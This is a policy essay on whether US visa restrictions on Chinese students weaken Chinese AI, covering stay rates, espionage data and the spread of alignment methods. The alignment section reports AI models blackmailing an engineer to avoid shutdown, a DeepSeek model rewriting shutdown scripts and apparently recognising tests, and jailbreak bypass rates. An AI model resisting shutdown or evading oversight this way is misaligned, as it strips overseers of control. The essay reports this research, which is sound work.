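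In the first edition of Johnston and Zegart's *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI’s Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, 63% of the DeepSeek contributors with American ties had spent just one year in the United States. That is too short for a doctorate and seems more like a research visit, so J-1 visas may have mattered more to DeepSeek than F-1 visas.

Johnston and Zegart also found that 70.3% of the researchers who had moved between countries ended up in China. This figure isn't a return rate, because they started from a Chinese company's author lists, which would almost never include a Tsinghua graduate who moved to California and joined Google. Sheehan and Zhuang started from researchers already in the United States and found that 87 in 100 stayed. The two findings are compatible, but the second is much closer to what *s* means in the model.

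One comparison suggests that foreign experience may matter more among the top researchers. Of the 31 people who worked on all seven papers, ten (32%) had worked only in China, compared with 53.5% of the wider group. However, some of the other 21 may have no recorded affiliation, and any foreign experience may have been outside the United States.

### What happened when research ties broke

The China Initiative provides a different kind of test because it made working with Americans harder for scientists in China. *Does Chinese Research Hinge on US Coauthors?* (Aghion, Antonin and colleagues, 2023) compared about 23,700 scientists in China who had relied heavily on American co-authors with about 17,900 who had relied on European ones. After weighting, the two groups had similar publication records, and both were exposed to other changes in Chinese science.

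After 2018 the first group published only 1–2% fewer papers relative to the second, but the quality of its work fell. These scientists published 12% fewer papers in the top 5% of journals. Their citations fell by about five a year, which Aghion and colleagues describe as 13% of the median, but this is only about 5% of the average of 99, which a few very highly cited scientists pull up. The declines were largest for the most productive scientists and for those in fields that Americans dominate. The effect had not faded by 2021, when the data end.

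This is good evidence that American ties improve Chinese science. Flynn and colleagues found little harm to scientists in China, but they measured how much people published, which hardly changed in this study either. China's dependence on American ties is also limited, since about half of its most-cited papers (the top 1% worldwide) had no author who was based in the United States or had ever worked there.

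The result is only indirect evidence about visa policy, because everyone in the study was already an established scientist in China and lost collaboration rather than training. The study also points to a possible risk of restriction, since scientists who had relied on American collaborators became more likely to publish on topics that the US military funds heavily. Aghion and colleagues suggest that the Chinese government may have steered them towards military research, though they did not test that explanation.

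Collaboration also means that a Chinese researcher who settles in California can still be useful to China. Xie and Freeman (2020), in *The Contribution of Chinese Diaspora Researchers to Global Science*, found that papers by Chinese researchers abroad were more likely than other foreign papers to cite work from China and to be cited by it. Xie and Freeman conclude that these researchers helped China catch up in science between 2000 and 2015.

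If someone who settles abroad is worth *v* to China, the threshold is multiplied by 1 − *v*. At *v* = 0.2 and a stay rate of 83%, it falls from 4.9 to 3.9. This strengthens the case for restriction, since refusing a student then deprives China of a contact as well as a possible returnee. *Gao Huajian and the China Talent Returnee Question*, by Hannas, Chang and Chou, instead argues that when a famous scientist moves back to China, the United States may lose less than people assume, and that China might have gained more by leaving the scientist abroad.

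### The best case for restriction

Averages may be misleading because one returnee who founds a company that changes what Chinese AI can do may contribute more than hundreds of ordinary researchers. In the example with 100 students, the 17 returnees have to bring home extra skill equal to that of 83 researchers, and a single exceptional person could supply all of it. Yang Zhilin of Moonshot AI and Yao Shunyu of Tencent are possible examples. VoxChina's *Returnees and Innovation* cites older research that found returnees had founded around a quarter of the high-tech firms in Beijing's Zhongguancun Science Park.

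Some supporters also care more about China's military use of research than about its total research strength. *Brain Scanning*, from the US National Defense University's Institute for National Strategic Studies, describes the loss of US-trained scientists to China, through relocation or remote collaboration, as a "significant force multiplier". The House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party argues that Beijing treats study abroad as a way to acquire technology, and traces the strategy to a 1950 agreement on exchanges with the Soviet Union. On this view, keeping one missile engineer out of an American laboratory may be worth losing several students who would have stayed and worked on medical imaging.

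The argument from exceptional people works only if American training turns good researchers into exceptional ones, and Yang and Yao might have done remarkable things without going to America. If founders succeed because of talent they already had, restriction backfires. At an 83% stay rate, about five students would stay in the United States for every one who returned, so refusing all of them gives China more potential founders and the United States fewer. Training could matter more for people who spend years at a leading AI company, where much of the know-how is tacit, but blocking doctorates is an indirect way to withhold that know-how.

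The military argument is stronger, as long as officials can tell who is likely to return to China and what they will work on. Someone on leave from a state laboratory probably means to go back. If only one in five of the people a rule stops would have stayed in the United States, the rule weakens China if American training would have raised the productivity of the other four by more than 25%. In testimony to the US Senate, Atkinson (2026) recommends better screening alongside wider limits on China's access to American science. But nobody seems to have published a stay rate for graduates of the eleven universities that Proclamation 10043 is thought to cover, so it is unknown whether the proclamation singles out people who are likely to return.

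Opponents of the restrictions reply that they give up an American advantage that China cannot easily copy. The Quincy Institute, which favours a less confrontational foreign policy, describes an American "capture effect" in which universities attract strong foreign students, bring them into research networks and keep many of them. *The Immigration Advantage in the U.S.-China Strategic Contest for STEM Talent* (Neufeld, 2024) also treats immigration as an American strength. The evidence favours opponents in the case of doctoral students in AI, mainly because so many of them stay. It is weaker for one-year visitors, most of whom would leave anyway.

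### Chips and open publication

Limits on advanced chips probably hold back Chinese AI more than visa rules do, though no study seems to compare the two directly. A shortage of chips slows experiments at every Chinese developer, wherever its staff trained. CSET estimates that Proclamation 10043 affects about 820 new doctoral students a year, while China had 612,500 doctoral students in 2023, according to Times Higher Education's *China's PhD expansion 'delays' graduate employment challenges*. If 83% of the 820 would have stayed in the United States, and half of them settle in third countries when refused, China gains the equivalent of about 130 researchers a year if *u* is 1 and loses about 430 if *u* is 5. Either number is small, even considering that few of China's doctoral students work on AI. Brookings argues that the contest depends on the conditions that produce talent rather than on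 chips. Even if that is right, American visa rules barely affect the conditions in which China trains its own researchers.

Open publication makes visa restrictions even less effective. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that important insights rarely stay in one institution or country because AI research is unusually open and researchers change jobs often. The more American developers publish, the less a returnee can bring home that isn't already public, and the smaller *u* becomes. Competition gives developers a reason to publish less, and if they do, people become a more important way for knowledge to spread.

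### What the United States loses

American officials usually care about their lead over China, and a restriction can weaken China and still shrink that lead. For each student refused, the United States loses *s*(1 + *u*) researchers' worth of work. Subtracting China's change from America's shows that the restriction improves America's relative position only if

(1 − 2*s*)(1 + *u*) > 1 − *d*

If half or more of the students would have stayed, the left side is zero or negative, so the restriction cannot improve America's position however valuable the training is. If 38% would have stayed and nobody settles elsewhere, *u* must exceed 3.2. If only 20% would have stayed, a *u* of 0.7 is enough, which is another reason to aim any restriction at students who are likely to return to China.

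The United States loses nothing from a visa refusal if an equally able student who would also stay in the country takes the refused student's place. Clemens and colleagues review research that found no sign of foreign students displacing Americans nationally, but some displacement at the most selective universities, where places are limited. Replacement is therefore most plausible at these universities, which have the laboratories that matter most to AI. Elsewhere, refusals may reduce opportunities for Americans. Stanford SCCEI reports that the growth in Chinese graduate students also expanded programmes and enrolment for Americans.

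Clemens and colleagues also estimate the cost to the American economy if the number of foreign STEM graduates from US universities fell permanently by a third. They calculate that the country would eventually have 6.2% fewer highly educated STEM workers and 11.5% fewer STEM workers with doctorates. They then apply an earlier estimate of how much foreign STEM workers raised productivity in American cities between 1990 and 2010, and project that annual productivity growth would be 0.08 to 0.16 percentage points lower. After a decade, the economy would be 0.8% to 1.6% smaller, a loss of $240 billion to $481 billion a year in an economy of today's size.

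The projection covers a decade in which the workforce is 6.2% smaller throughout, but a cut in new graduates would take 20 years or more to shrink the workforce that much. The productivity estimate may be too high for the whole country, since part of what a city gains from skilled immigrants could come at the expense of other cities. Two of the three economists and lawyers behind the projection have worked at the Institute for Progress, which campaigns for more skilled immigration, though they set out their method clearly enough for others to check.

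The scenario also covers students of every nationality. Chinese students made up about 16% of STEM graduate students at US universities when CSET counted them, and all foreign students together earn about 44% of STEM master's degrees and doctorates. A one-third fall among Chinese students alone would cost perhaps a third as much, or $80–160 billion a year on the same assumptions. Their share of the cost could be higher because Chinese doctoral graduates stay in the US more often than most foreign graduates.

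## Do visa restrictions keep alignment methods from Chinese developers?

Visa restrictions probably do little to keep alignment methods from Chinese developers. Most of these methods are public, Chinese researchers already use them, and the clearest gaps in Chinese practice seem to come more from weak incentives than from missing knowledge. The restrictions may, however, keep Chinese researchers from gaining experience inside the largest American AI companies.

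Anyone can read papers, run released code and study the documents in which developers describe how their models should behave. It is harder to learn from a text how to judge the quality of training examples, build a test that finds real failures, or decide when a worrying result should delay a release.

### What a Chinese team could take from one paper

In May 2026 Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, published a method that shows what visa restrictions can and cannot keep from Chinese developers. Earlier Claude models had sometimes behaved badly in fictional dilemmas, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) looked for training that would stop this.

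They first trained a model on about 10,000 examples of an AI behaving well in very similar dilemmas. This only reduced misbehaviour from 22% to 15% of cases. Examples in which the AI also reasoned about its values reduced it to about 3%, and a larger set of them to about 1%. They then tried conversations in which a user faces the dilemma and the AI only gives advice. These worked equally well with about one twenty-eighth as much text.

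To produce the conversations, a Claude model writes a difficult request for advice, improves it, and drafts a reply. It then rewrites the reply to fit Anthropic's "constitution", a public statement of how Claude should act. Rewriting the reply matters most, because the misbehaviour rate was 19% without it.

| What the method needs | What a Chinese team could get | What it would lack |
| --- | --- | --- |
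| A statement of intended behaviour | Anthropic's constitution, or its own version | Anthropic's experience of training on it |
| Training conversations | The recipe, and the effect of skipping key steps | The data Anthropic uses for its released models |
| A model to write them | Any strong Chinese model | Evidence that the recipe works as well with that model |
| Further training with rewards | A general description | Anthropic's reward models and training environments |
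| Proof that the model improved | Published tests of the same kind | Anthropic's internal audits |

Some of the missing items may not matter much. Kutasov and colleagues got worse results when they selected training examples with Anthropic's own preference model, which scores answers, than when they used a simpler filter.

They also wrote down lessons that newcomers normally learn from colleagues. One is that training on scenarios close to the test can improve the test score without improving the model's behaviour elsewhere. A Chinese engineer who reads this warning can avoid the mistake without having worked in California.

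She would still have to judge the conversations herself. If the rewritten replies sounded principled but gave bad advice, she would have to notice, work out which instruction caused it and try again. Kutasov and colleagues say that going through many versions of a dataset was among the most important parts of their work, but readers see only some of them. They also mention, but do not describe, "more prosaic improvements" to Claude's training. A capable Chinese team could therefore probably repeat the experiment, but that would not give it a model as well aligned as Claude.

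### Copying a laser

The classic study of this problem, *The TEA Set* (Collins 1974), examines British laboratories' attempts to build a new kind of gas laser that a Canadian defence laboratory had announced in 1970. Harry Collins, a sociologist, interviewed scientists at seven British laboratories and at the five North American ones that had helped pass on the technique.

Nobody he spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, although several had tried. One scientist at the Canadian laboratory told him that a published article was "never enough to enable anyone else to do it". Some scientists kept details from competitors by answering visitors' questions truthfully but volunteering nothing more.

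In other cases the experts did not know which details mattered. One laboratory gave others equations for the shape of the laser's electrodes and implied that the shape had to be very precise. A British laboratory found the electrodes impossible to make. Another filed them roughly to shape, and an American laboratory used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both lasers worked.

The comparison with AI holds in two respects. AI companies also compete, so they have reason to publish enough to win credit and withhold the rest. A reader of *Teaching Claude Why* also may not know which parts of the method she must follow exactly and which she can do roughly.

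The comparison with lasers fails in other ways. A team can copy software exactly, whereas Collins heard of one group that built a seemingly perfect copy of a working laser and could not get it to work. Kutasov and colleagues also measured the effect of leaving out a step, which the early laser articles did not do.

Experience is also more valuable in AI than in laser building because failures can be harder to detect. Builders know a laser is faulty when it doesn't fire, but a team could copy an alignment method badly and never find out, because a model can pass its tests and still misbehave in use.

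Collins traced twelve links through which laboratories learned to build the laser. Only four involved someone moving for a long period, and the rest were visits and telephone calls, so his findings do not show that learning a technique takes years abroad. A British and a French laboratory had also been developing an advanced version on their own, and were at most six months behind the Canadians.

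Distance can cause much longer delays. Collins (2001), in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire*, describes a Russian measurement of sapphire crystals that Western scientists first managed to repeat in 1999, about 20 years later. He attributes at least part of the delay to tacit knowledge. Few delays in AI are likely to last that long, because so many people work on the same problems.

### Nuclear locks for a rival

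In *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding studied when nuclear powers help rivals make their weapons safer. One technology he examined was the permissive action link, a lock that prevents anyone from using a nuclear weapon without a code. The United States shared the basic idea with the Soviet Union in the 1960s but declined to help China with such locks in the 1990s.

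Ding's explanation depends partly on how complex the technology is. An official can describe a simple lock in a speech, but a more complex system requires tacit knowledge, so scientists from both sides must work together closely. That takes trust and risks revealing how the weapons work. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) uses the same precedent to suggest that the United States may again want its competitors to be safer out of self-interest.

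The comparison is useful because alignment, too, has parts that are easy to describe and parts that take close contact to teach. It also shows that a government can help a rival with safety during an arms race.

But a nuclear lock is a separate device, and engineers can explain how it works without explaining how to build a bomb. Alignment is harder to separate from capabilities, because alignment training changes the model itself. A government with nuclear weapons also has a different incentive, since it badly wants to stop its own officers from using them without permission. An AI company pays for safety tests itself, but much of the harm they prevent would fall on other people.

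### What Chinese developers do now

DeepSeek recently paid Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, to test one of its models. DeepSeek let Concordia AI publish the results and had no say over the findings. Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) found that the model was much safer than its predecessor. With guardrails (protections added around the model), it was at least as safe as comparable open-weight models.

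The model was much easier to misuse without guardrails. Its safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100 when testers kept adapting their attempts to get around its safeguards. Guardrails restored 18 to 47 points, but anyone who downloads the model can run it without them.

In tests without guardrails, the model rewrote shutdown scripts in 40% of relevant cases to avoid being switched off. With guardrails, it did so in 12%. Concordia AI warns against relying too much on such results, because the model often seemed to recognise that it was being tested.

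The tests themselves show that methods have spread. One benchmark that Concordia AI used, Agentic-Misalignment, shares its name with Anthropic's blackmail research, which Kutasov and colleagues followed up on. A Chinese evaluator can run such a test without hiring anyone from Anthropic.

US government findings have been less favourable. In September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal testing body, reported that DeepSeek's most secure model at the time complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to bypass its safeguards, compared with 8% for the American models it tested. Those results are more than a year old, and Concordia AI used different tests, so the two evaluations do not show how far DeepSeek has closed the gap. In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) warned that Chinese models can behave differently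 from others in ways that ordinary evaluations may miss.

ByteDance, which owns TikTok, set up a separate alignment department in October 2026. AsiaOne's *China's ByteDance sets up AI safety team, launches global hiring drive* (2026) reports that the company began by trying to hire ten researchers and promised them computing resources comparable to those of the teams that build its best models. According to Caijing's *字节跳动 Seed 单独设立大模型安全与对齐部门* (2026), the department will write specifications for model behaviour, run safety evaluations, do alignment training and watch for risks such as models helping with biological weapons. A state-backed newspaper described it as the first standalone department of its kind at a leading Chinese AI developer.

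Most Chinese developers publish little about safety. The American research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies had released since 2021. Only 31 had published safety results that researchers could match to the model, and nine had them by release, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). The companies may have run tests without publishing them. The total also includes models from as far back as 2021, when models were much weaker and there was less reason to test them.

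Chinese academic research on AI safety is growing quickly. EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026) reports that Concordia AI counted 57 papers on the safety of advanced AI in April 2026, up from about 36 in June 2025. Most of the research groups are at universities. Some of the researchers are looking for the same kinds of failure that worry American researchers. Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* describes a wave of Chinese studies in which AI agents put finishing a task ahead of safety or disguised bad actions as legitimate ones.

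### Missing knowledge or weak incentives?

Visa restrictions can limit Chinese developers' use of alignment methods only by keeping them from learning those methods. If a company knows how to test a model and chooses not to, admitting more students to American universities will not change its decision.

The lack of published results seems to be mainly due to incentives, since a company that has tested a model needs no special skill to publish a table of scores. DeepSeek's latest results also suggest that a company can improve quickly once it tries. Judging by their version numbers, the two models that Concordia AI compared were less than four months apart, which is too short for new doctoral graduates to explain the improvement.

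American developers can all hire from the same pool of experienced people, yet their safety grades differ. In December 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risks, graded eight developers in its AI Safety Index. Anthropic and OpenAI each got a C+. Meta and xAI got a D, the same grade as the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Z.ai, so being in California evidently does not ensure that a company is careful. Alibaba, also Chinese, got a D−. A panel of experts decides the grades and gives credit for publication as well as good practice, so the index does not measure how much know-how each company has.

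Chinese rules give developers some reason to test their models, but officials also have other priorities. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* reports that a major state-affiliated think tank accepted that people could lose control of very advanced AI, but gave this risk medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely soon. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) argues that the Communist Party's political goals remain central to its view of AI safety. A company might therefore put more effort into checking that a model avoids forbidden political topics than whether it resists being shut down.

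Official interest in AI safety has grown during 2026. A new AI safety standards group first met in March, and its chair called for "anticipating frontier risks in advance", according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*. In July the authorities began building a safety benchmark for AI models, according to Chen's *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (2026). ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* reports that a state-affiliated institute has invited companies to register for its tests.

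China's record in other industries suggests that its companies can learn demanding safety practices when they have to. In a profile by Schmidt Sciences, a research funder, Ding points out that China has a remarkable safety record in civil aviation and nuclear power. But these industries could draw on decades of foreign experience, and a plane crash is much harder to overlook than a fault in an AI model's behavior.

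There is also some evidence that Chinese developers lack knowledge of alignment methods. In May 2026 Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* reported that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated. If companies simply did not care about safety, both should have stagnated. Loss of control is harder to test for, so experience may matter more for preventing it. But Chinese law and customers also give companies more reason to prevent misuse, and American developers have not solved loss of control either.

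### Who has taken safety methods to China?

There seems to be no well-documented case of someone learning a particular alignment method at an American company and then introducing it at a Chinese one. The best-known returnees, such as Yang Zhilin of Moonshot AI and Yao Shunyu of Tencent, lead general AI development.

ByteDance comes closest to showing a link between US experience and alignment work at a Chinese developer. According to Caijing, the head of its new alignment department reports to Wu Yonghui, who runs the company's AI research. Wu earned a doctorate at the University of California, Riverside, and spent many years at Google before joining ByteDance in 2025. That experience may have influenced the decision to set up the department, but no source reports that it did, and growing official concern about AI agents could also explain the decision.

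US-trained people are easier to find in Chinese safety research and policy. Zhou Bowen, who chairs the new standards group and directs the Shanghai AI Laboratory, earned a doctorate in Colorado and worked for IBM in the United States. Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner at Tsinghua who has warned about extreme risks from AI, taught at Stanford and Princeton before moving to Beijing in 2004. Both worked in America long before Proclamation 10043, and neither went there to learn modern alignment methods, which barely existed at the time. They may have brought back professional contacts and a habit of working with foreigners, which could matter as much as any technique.

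The lack of cases is weak evidence that little know-how has travelled. Lizzi Lee told Times Higher Education that the knowledge a returning researcher brings is tacit, such as a sense of which research questions are most useful. Companies rarely announce where an engineer picked up such skills, including how to read test results carefully.

By a rough calculation, Proclamation 10043 deprives China of less than one person a year with serious experience of alignment. CSET estimates that the proclamation affects about 820 new doctoral students a year, of whom about 140 would have gone home at the official stay rate. The calculation assumes that one in ten of those 140 worked on AI and that one in twenty of the AI researchers had serious experience of alignment. Both fractions are guesses, and the calculation leaves out visiting researchers and the wider fall in visas since 2025. Even one person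 could make a difference to a department starting with ten vacancies.

### Do alignment methods also make models more useful?

Alignment methods often make models more useful, and the main objection to letting them spread is that China's army and censors could benefit too. In 2022 OpenAI used people's ratings of a model's answers to train it to follow instructions, a method that grew out of alignment research. People preferred its answers to those of an ordinary model more than a hundred times its size. ByteDance's researchers call safety and alignment core capabilities that determine whether a company can deploy a model widely, according to a recruitment notice reported by AsiaOne.

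Supporters of cooperation reply that the risk depends on the kind of safety work. Learning how to tell whether a model recognises a test, for example, does little to help a developer build a stronger model, while learning how to design rewards for AI agents probably helps a great deal. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) considers each area separately and favours shared protocols and ways of verifying what the other side is doing.

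This reply works well for governments choosing what to discuss at a meeting but less well for visas, because an engineer who spends three years at an American company will learn both kinds of skill.

The most useful alignment methods have already spread to Chinese developers. Chinese companies have long trained their models on human ratings, and they can study whatever American companies publish next. The House Homeland Security Committee says that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models, which also requires no visa. The main thing still scarce is the judgement needed to find and interpret failures. That judgement helps companies sell reliable products, but it probably adds less to China's AI capabilities than the methods China already has.

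### Routes that need no student visa

Chinese and American researchers can still meet at conferences such as NeurIPS, but in March 2026 its organisers published a handbook that seemed to bar papers from many organisations that are subject to US restrictions. According to Wired's *AI Research Is Getting Harder to Separate From Geopolitics*, the rule would have affected researchers at Tencent and Huawei, though US law did not require such a ban on academic publishing.

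Some senior Chinese researchers resigned from roles at NeurIPS, and the China Computer Federation urged its members to withdraw unless the rule changed (Caixin Global, *Top AI Conference Tightens Sanctions Compliance Snaring Chinese Tech Giants*, 2026). China's largest federation of scientists then announced a boycott (The Standard, *China boycotts top AI conference after ban on papers*). It complained that the rule "introduces political hegemony into academic exchanges" (Tang, *China Science Body Condemns NeurIPS Over Alleged Politicization*, 2026).

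The organisers apologised and said they had linked to the wrong government tool, which covered far more organisations than they had to exclude. The revised rule applies only to organisations on a narrower list, which the US government uses mainly for terrorist and criminal groups. The Transmitter's *Neuroscience conference policy draws confusion, apology* notes that the handbook still says the conference must obey US sanctions, so a change in those sanctions could exclude Chinese companies again.

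The dispute may have done lasting damage. The Wire China's *The AI Science Separation* (2026) quotes a scientist on the conference's organising committee who wrote afterwards, "We cannot always tie our destiny to rules formulated by others." It also reports that the share of papers with both Chinese and American authors had been falling for several years.

Chinese researchers can attend conferences more easily than they can study at American universities. Proclamation 10043 covers F and J visas, so it does not stop a Beihang graduate from seeking a short-term business visa to attend a conference. Organisers can also hold events outside the United States. In 2025 NeurIPS added a second site in Mexico City, partly for people who had trouble entering the country. But attending a conference talk is more like reading a published paper than spending a year in a laboratory. Attendees are more likely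 to learn something useful from talking to researchers afterwards about what went wrong in their work.

Specialists also meet in China. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian AI pioneer who now works on the technology's risks, took part in a safety forum in Shanghai in July 2026, according to Concordia AI. In 2025 China launched a network of institutions that it describes as its counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). The network gives foreign experts someone to talk to, but these meetings mainly bring together officials and senior academics. The engineers who train models for DeepSeek or Alibaba have less chance to learn from them, especially now that China restricts foreign travel by some AI staff.

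Training in a third country is a closer substitute for an American doctorate. Yang Yaodong, who leads an alignment research group at Peking University, earned his doctorate at University College London. His group has published widely used methods and data for training safer models, so he is a clearer example of a returnee working on alignment than anyone who came back from the United States. But Britain screens Chinese applicants in sensitive subjects, and both Britain and Singapore have fewer companies building the most advanced models than California does.

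Chinese companies can also hire in California. ByteDance is offering some of its new alignment jobs in San Jose, where it could recruit an American or a Chinese green card holder who has worked for a leading developer. That person could review test results with colleagues in Beijing by video call every day. Confidentiality agreements with former employers would limit what the researcher could pass on, but they do not cover general skill and judgement. Student visa rules do not affect this arrangement, though American restrictions on Chinese companies could.

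## Who supports the restrictions, who opposes them, and why?

Supporters mostly argue that Chinese students strengthen China's military and industry, a few by spying and many more by taking home what they learn. Opponents mostly argue that the United States depends on the students who stay. Nearly everyone accepts some screening. Hardly anyone on either side seems to have considered how the rules affect the spread of AI safety methods.

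### Espionage

Trump justified Proclamation 10043 as protection against the theft of technology for the PLA, and Rubio's 2025 plan rested on similar fears. The National Association of Scholars applauded that plan in its *Statement on Trump Administration's Chinese Student Visa Policy*, citing threats to national security. George Fishman of the Center for Immigration Studies goes further in *Espionage 101* (2025) and suggests barring all Chinese students and exchange visitors, or at least those in STEM and other fields useful to the PLA.

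The best-known AI case involves Linwei Ding, a Google software engineer. According to the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, he copied more than 2,000 pages of confidential files while setting up an AI company in China. The files described Google's AI chips and the software that links thousands of them into a supercomputer. A jury convicted him in January 2026 on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets.

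In August the judge threw out part of the verdict (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). The theft convictions stand, but the judge found too little evidence that Ding had meant to work with the Chinese government, and called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" (Law360, *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*). Ding is appealing, and the State Department has since sanctioned his business network (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*).

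The Ding case shows that one employee can take valuable know-how about AI capabilities. It is weak evidence about students, because Ding worked for Google when he took the files.

Cases involving students are harder to find. The clearest is that of Ji Chaoqun, who gathered personal data for Chinese intelligence. Riley Moore, a Republican congressman from West Virginia, cites five University of Michigan students found near Camp Grayling, a military training site (Adams, 2025, *W.Va. Lawmaker Aims to Ban Chinese Nationals From Student Visas*). Prosecutors charged the five with offences such as lying to investigators, but not with espionage.

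*Espionage, Espionage-Related Crimes, and Immigration* (Nowrasteh 2021), a Cato Institute study, is the best attempt at a base rate of espionage. It counts everyone identified as having spied on American soil between 1990 and 2019, including people who broke arms-export laws. The figure for people born in China comes from a Cato summary of the same research.

| Place of birth | Identified spies, 1990–2019 | Chance per person per year |
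| --- | --- | --- |
| United States | 583 | 1 in 13.1 million |
| All other countries | 890 | 1 in 2.2 million |
| China | 184 | 1 in 404,000 |

Someone born in China was about 32 times as likely as someone born in America to be identified as a spy, but the risk was still tiny. If the same rate applied to today's 254,458 Chinese students, about two would be caught every three years. Students may differ from other Chinese-born residents, and many spies are never caught. Even if the authorities catch only one spy in a hundred, about 63 students a year would be spying, or one in 4,000.

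Nowrasteh concludes that the government should keep excluding suspected spies, but that banning travel or immigration from China would do more harm than good.

Supporters of restriction often cite the statistic that China was involved in more than 90% of the Justice Department's state-linked economic espionage cases from 2011 to 2018, which Fishman quotes from a department official's testimony. That is a good reason for counterintelligence officers to concentrate on China, but the share could be that high even if almost no Chinese students were spies.

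Another figure, $600 billion, is misused as the cost of spying by Chinese students. It appears in the Washington Examiner's *New warning about Chinese student ‘espionage,’ which costs US $600 billion* (2025), an article about a paper from the Federation for American Immigration Reform, which wants less immigration. The FBI's *China* (2024), a briefing for universities, gives the same number as the top of a range for the combined yearly cost of counterfeit goods, pirated software and stolen trade secrets. Most of that has nothing to do with students. The FBI also tells universities that the vast majority of Chinese students and researchers are there for legitimate academic reasons.

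CSIS, a Washington security think tank, lists 224 reported cases of Chinese espionage against the United States since 2000 and thinks the true number is higher. It calls Chinese nationals who come to work or study "a fertile ground for recruitment", because many plan to return to China or have close family there whom officials could threaten. But 46% of the cases involved hacking, which generally doesn't require a visa.

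Michael Feinberg, who spent most of his FBI career working against Chinese intelligence, accepts that the threat is serious but thinks limits on students are aimed at the wrong people. In *Students, Spies, and Self-Inflicted Wounds* (Feinberg 2025), he writes that most academic offenders are postdoctoral researchers on J visas. He also argues that Chinese students are among the best people for American agencies to recruit as sources, since many later rise to senior positions at home. He gives no figures for either claim and admits that many former colleagues would strongly disagree. He wrongly says that the fixed-stay rule would not affect J visas. If he is right about postdoctoral researchers, though, screening J-1 applicants would do more good than cutting the number of F-1 students.

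### Training a rival's workforce

Even if few students spy, supporters of the restrictions fear that China's military will benefit from what students learn legally. A student can take ordinary courses, break no law and then join a weapons laboratory in Harbin. The House Select Committee on the CCP warns that the United States risks training "the next generation of engineers, scientists, and weapons designers" for the PLA.

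Rep. Riley Moore compares the present with the Cold War in his office's statement *Rep. Moore's Stop CCP VISAs Act Would Halt Issuance of Student Visas*: "I don't remember us having 300,000 Soviets studying here." The comparison leaves out that Soviet exchange students generally had to go home, whereas about 83% of Chinese doctoral graduates in science and engineering stay in America for years.

Moore's bill would end Chinese study in America almost entirely. The Senate text, U.S. Congress' *Stop CCP VISAs Act of 2025* (2025), forbids issuing F, J or M (vocational student) visas to Chinese nationals for study or research. It also forbids giving them the corresponding legal status, so a Chinese worker already in the country could not switch to F-1 status to take a degree. Unlike Proclamation 10043, it covers undergraduates and every field. It allows no waivers, according to Modern Action,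 a website that tracks bills. But the bill does not mention the H-1B, so American companies could still hire from China.

Few members of Congress have backed the Stop CCP VISAs Act. The American Institute of Physics' page on the bill lists 14 cosponsors for the House version, all Republicans, and no action since Moore introduced it in March 2025. Together with Moore, the cosponsors make up about 3% of the House. The Senate version went to the Judiciary Committee. Neither version seems to have advanced since, and both will expire when this Congress ends in January 2027. An earlier bill from Senators Tom Cotton and Marsha Blackburn would have barred Chinese nationals only from graduate study in STEM.

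Some Republicans want to go beyond the bill. In July 2026 Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida congresswoman, asked Rubio to cancel every Chinese student's visa and stop issuing new ones while the government reviewed its vetting. IANS's *US Congresswoman seeks revocation of Chinese student visas* (2026) reports that her reason was China's alleged interference in American elections. She describes a theft of voter files, but that was a hacking campaign, so it is a weak argument for removing students.

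Conservatives disagree about a ban. The Federalist's *Trump’s Chinese Student Visa Policy Is An Un-American Security Risk* (2025) argues that the right number of Chinese students is zero. Five months earlier, the same magazine's *Ending All Visas for Chinese Students* (2025) argued the opposite, calling Moore's bill a gift to the Communist Party's recruiters. It cites Qian Xuesen, a rocket scientist whom the United States deported in 1955 and who then led China's missile programme. Qian had already spent 20 years in America and was a leading expert, so his case is a better argument against driving out established scientists than against refusing new students.

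The Select Committee's proposals, which stop short of a total ban, include the wider list of barred universities and companies, limits on OPT for Chinese students in sensitive subjects, and a review by the Defense Department, DHS and FBI of every graduate applicant in a controlled field. Like Moore's bill, they do not account for how many students would have stayed in the United States.

### American jobs, places and tuition

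The Select Committee also argues that Chinese students take opportunities from Americans. It found 402 Chinese graduate students at one university who were paid through federal grants or contracts, and it calls every funded post that goes to a Chinese student a potential opportunity denied to an American. Trump and DHS defend the H-1B fees with a similar argument about jobs.

These arguments are weakest for AI researchers, who are scarce and often very well paid. Funded doctoral students also earn their funding by running experiments or teaching. Clemens and colleagues' review suggests that foreign students take places from Americans only at the most selective universities.

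Universities reply that foreign students help pay for other students' education. The Association of American Universities, which represents leading research universities, joined the Chamber of Commerce's lawsuit against the original H-1B fee. The American Council on Education, which represents colleges of all kinds, asked DHS to exempt colleges. Migration Information Source cites a NAFSA estimate that all foreign students added $43.8 billion to the US economy in 2023–24. The Chinese share would be about $11 billion if Chinese students spent as much per person as the others.

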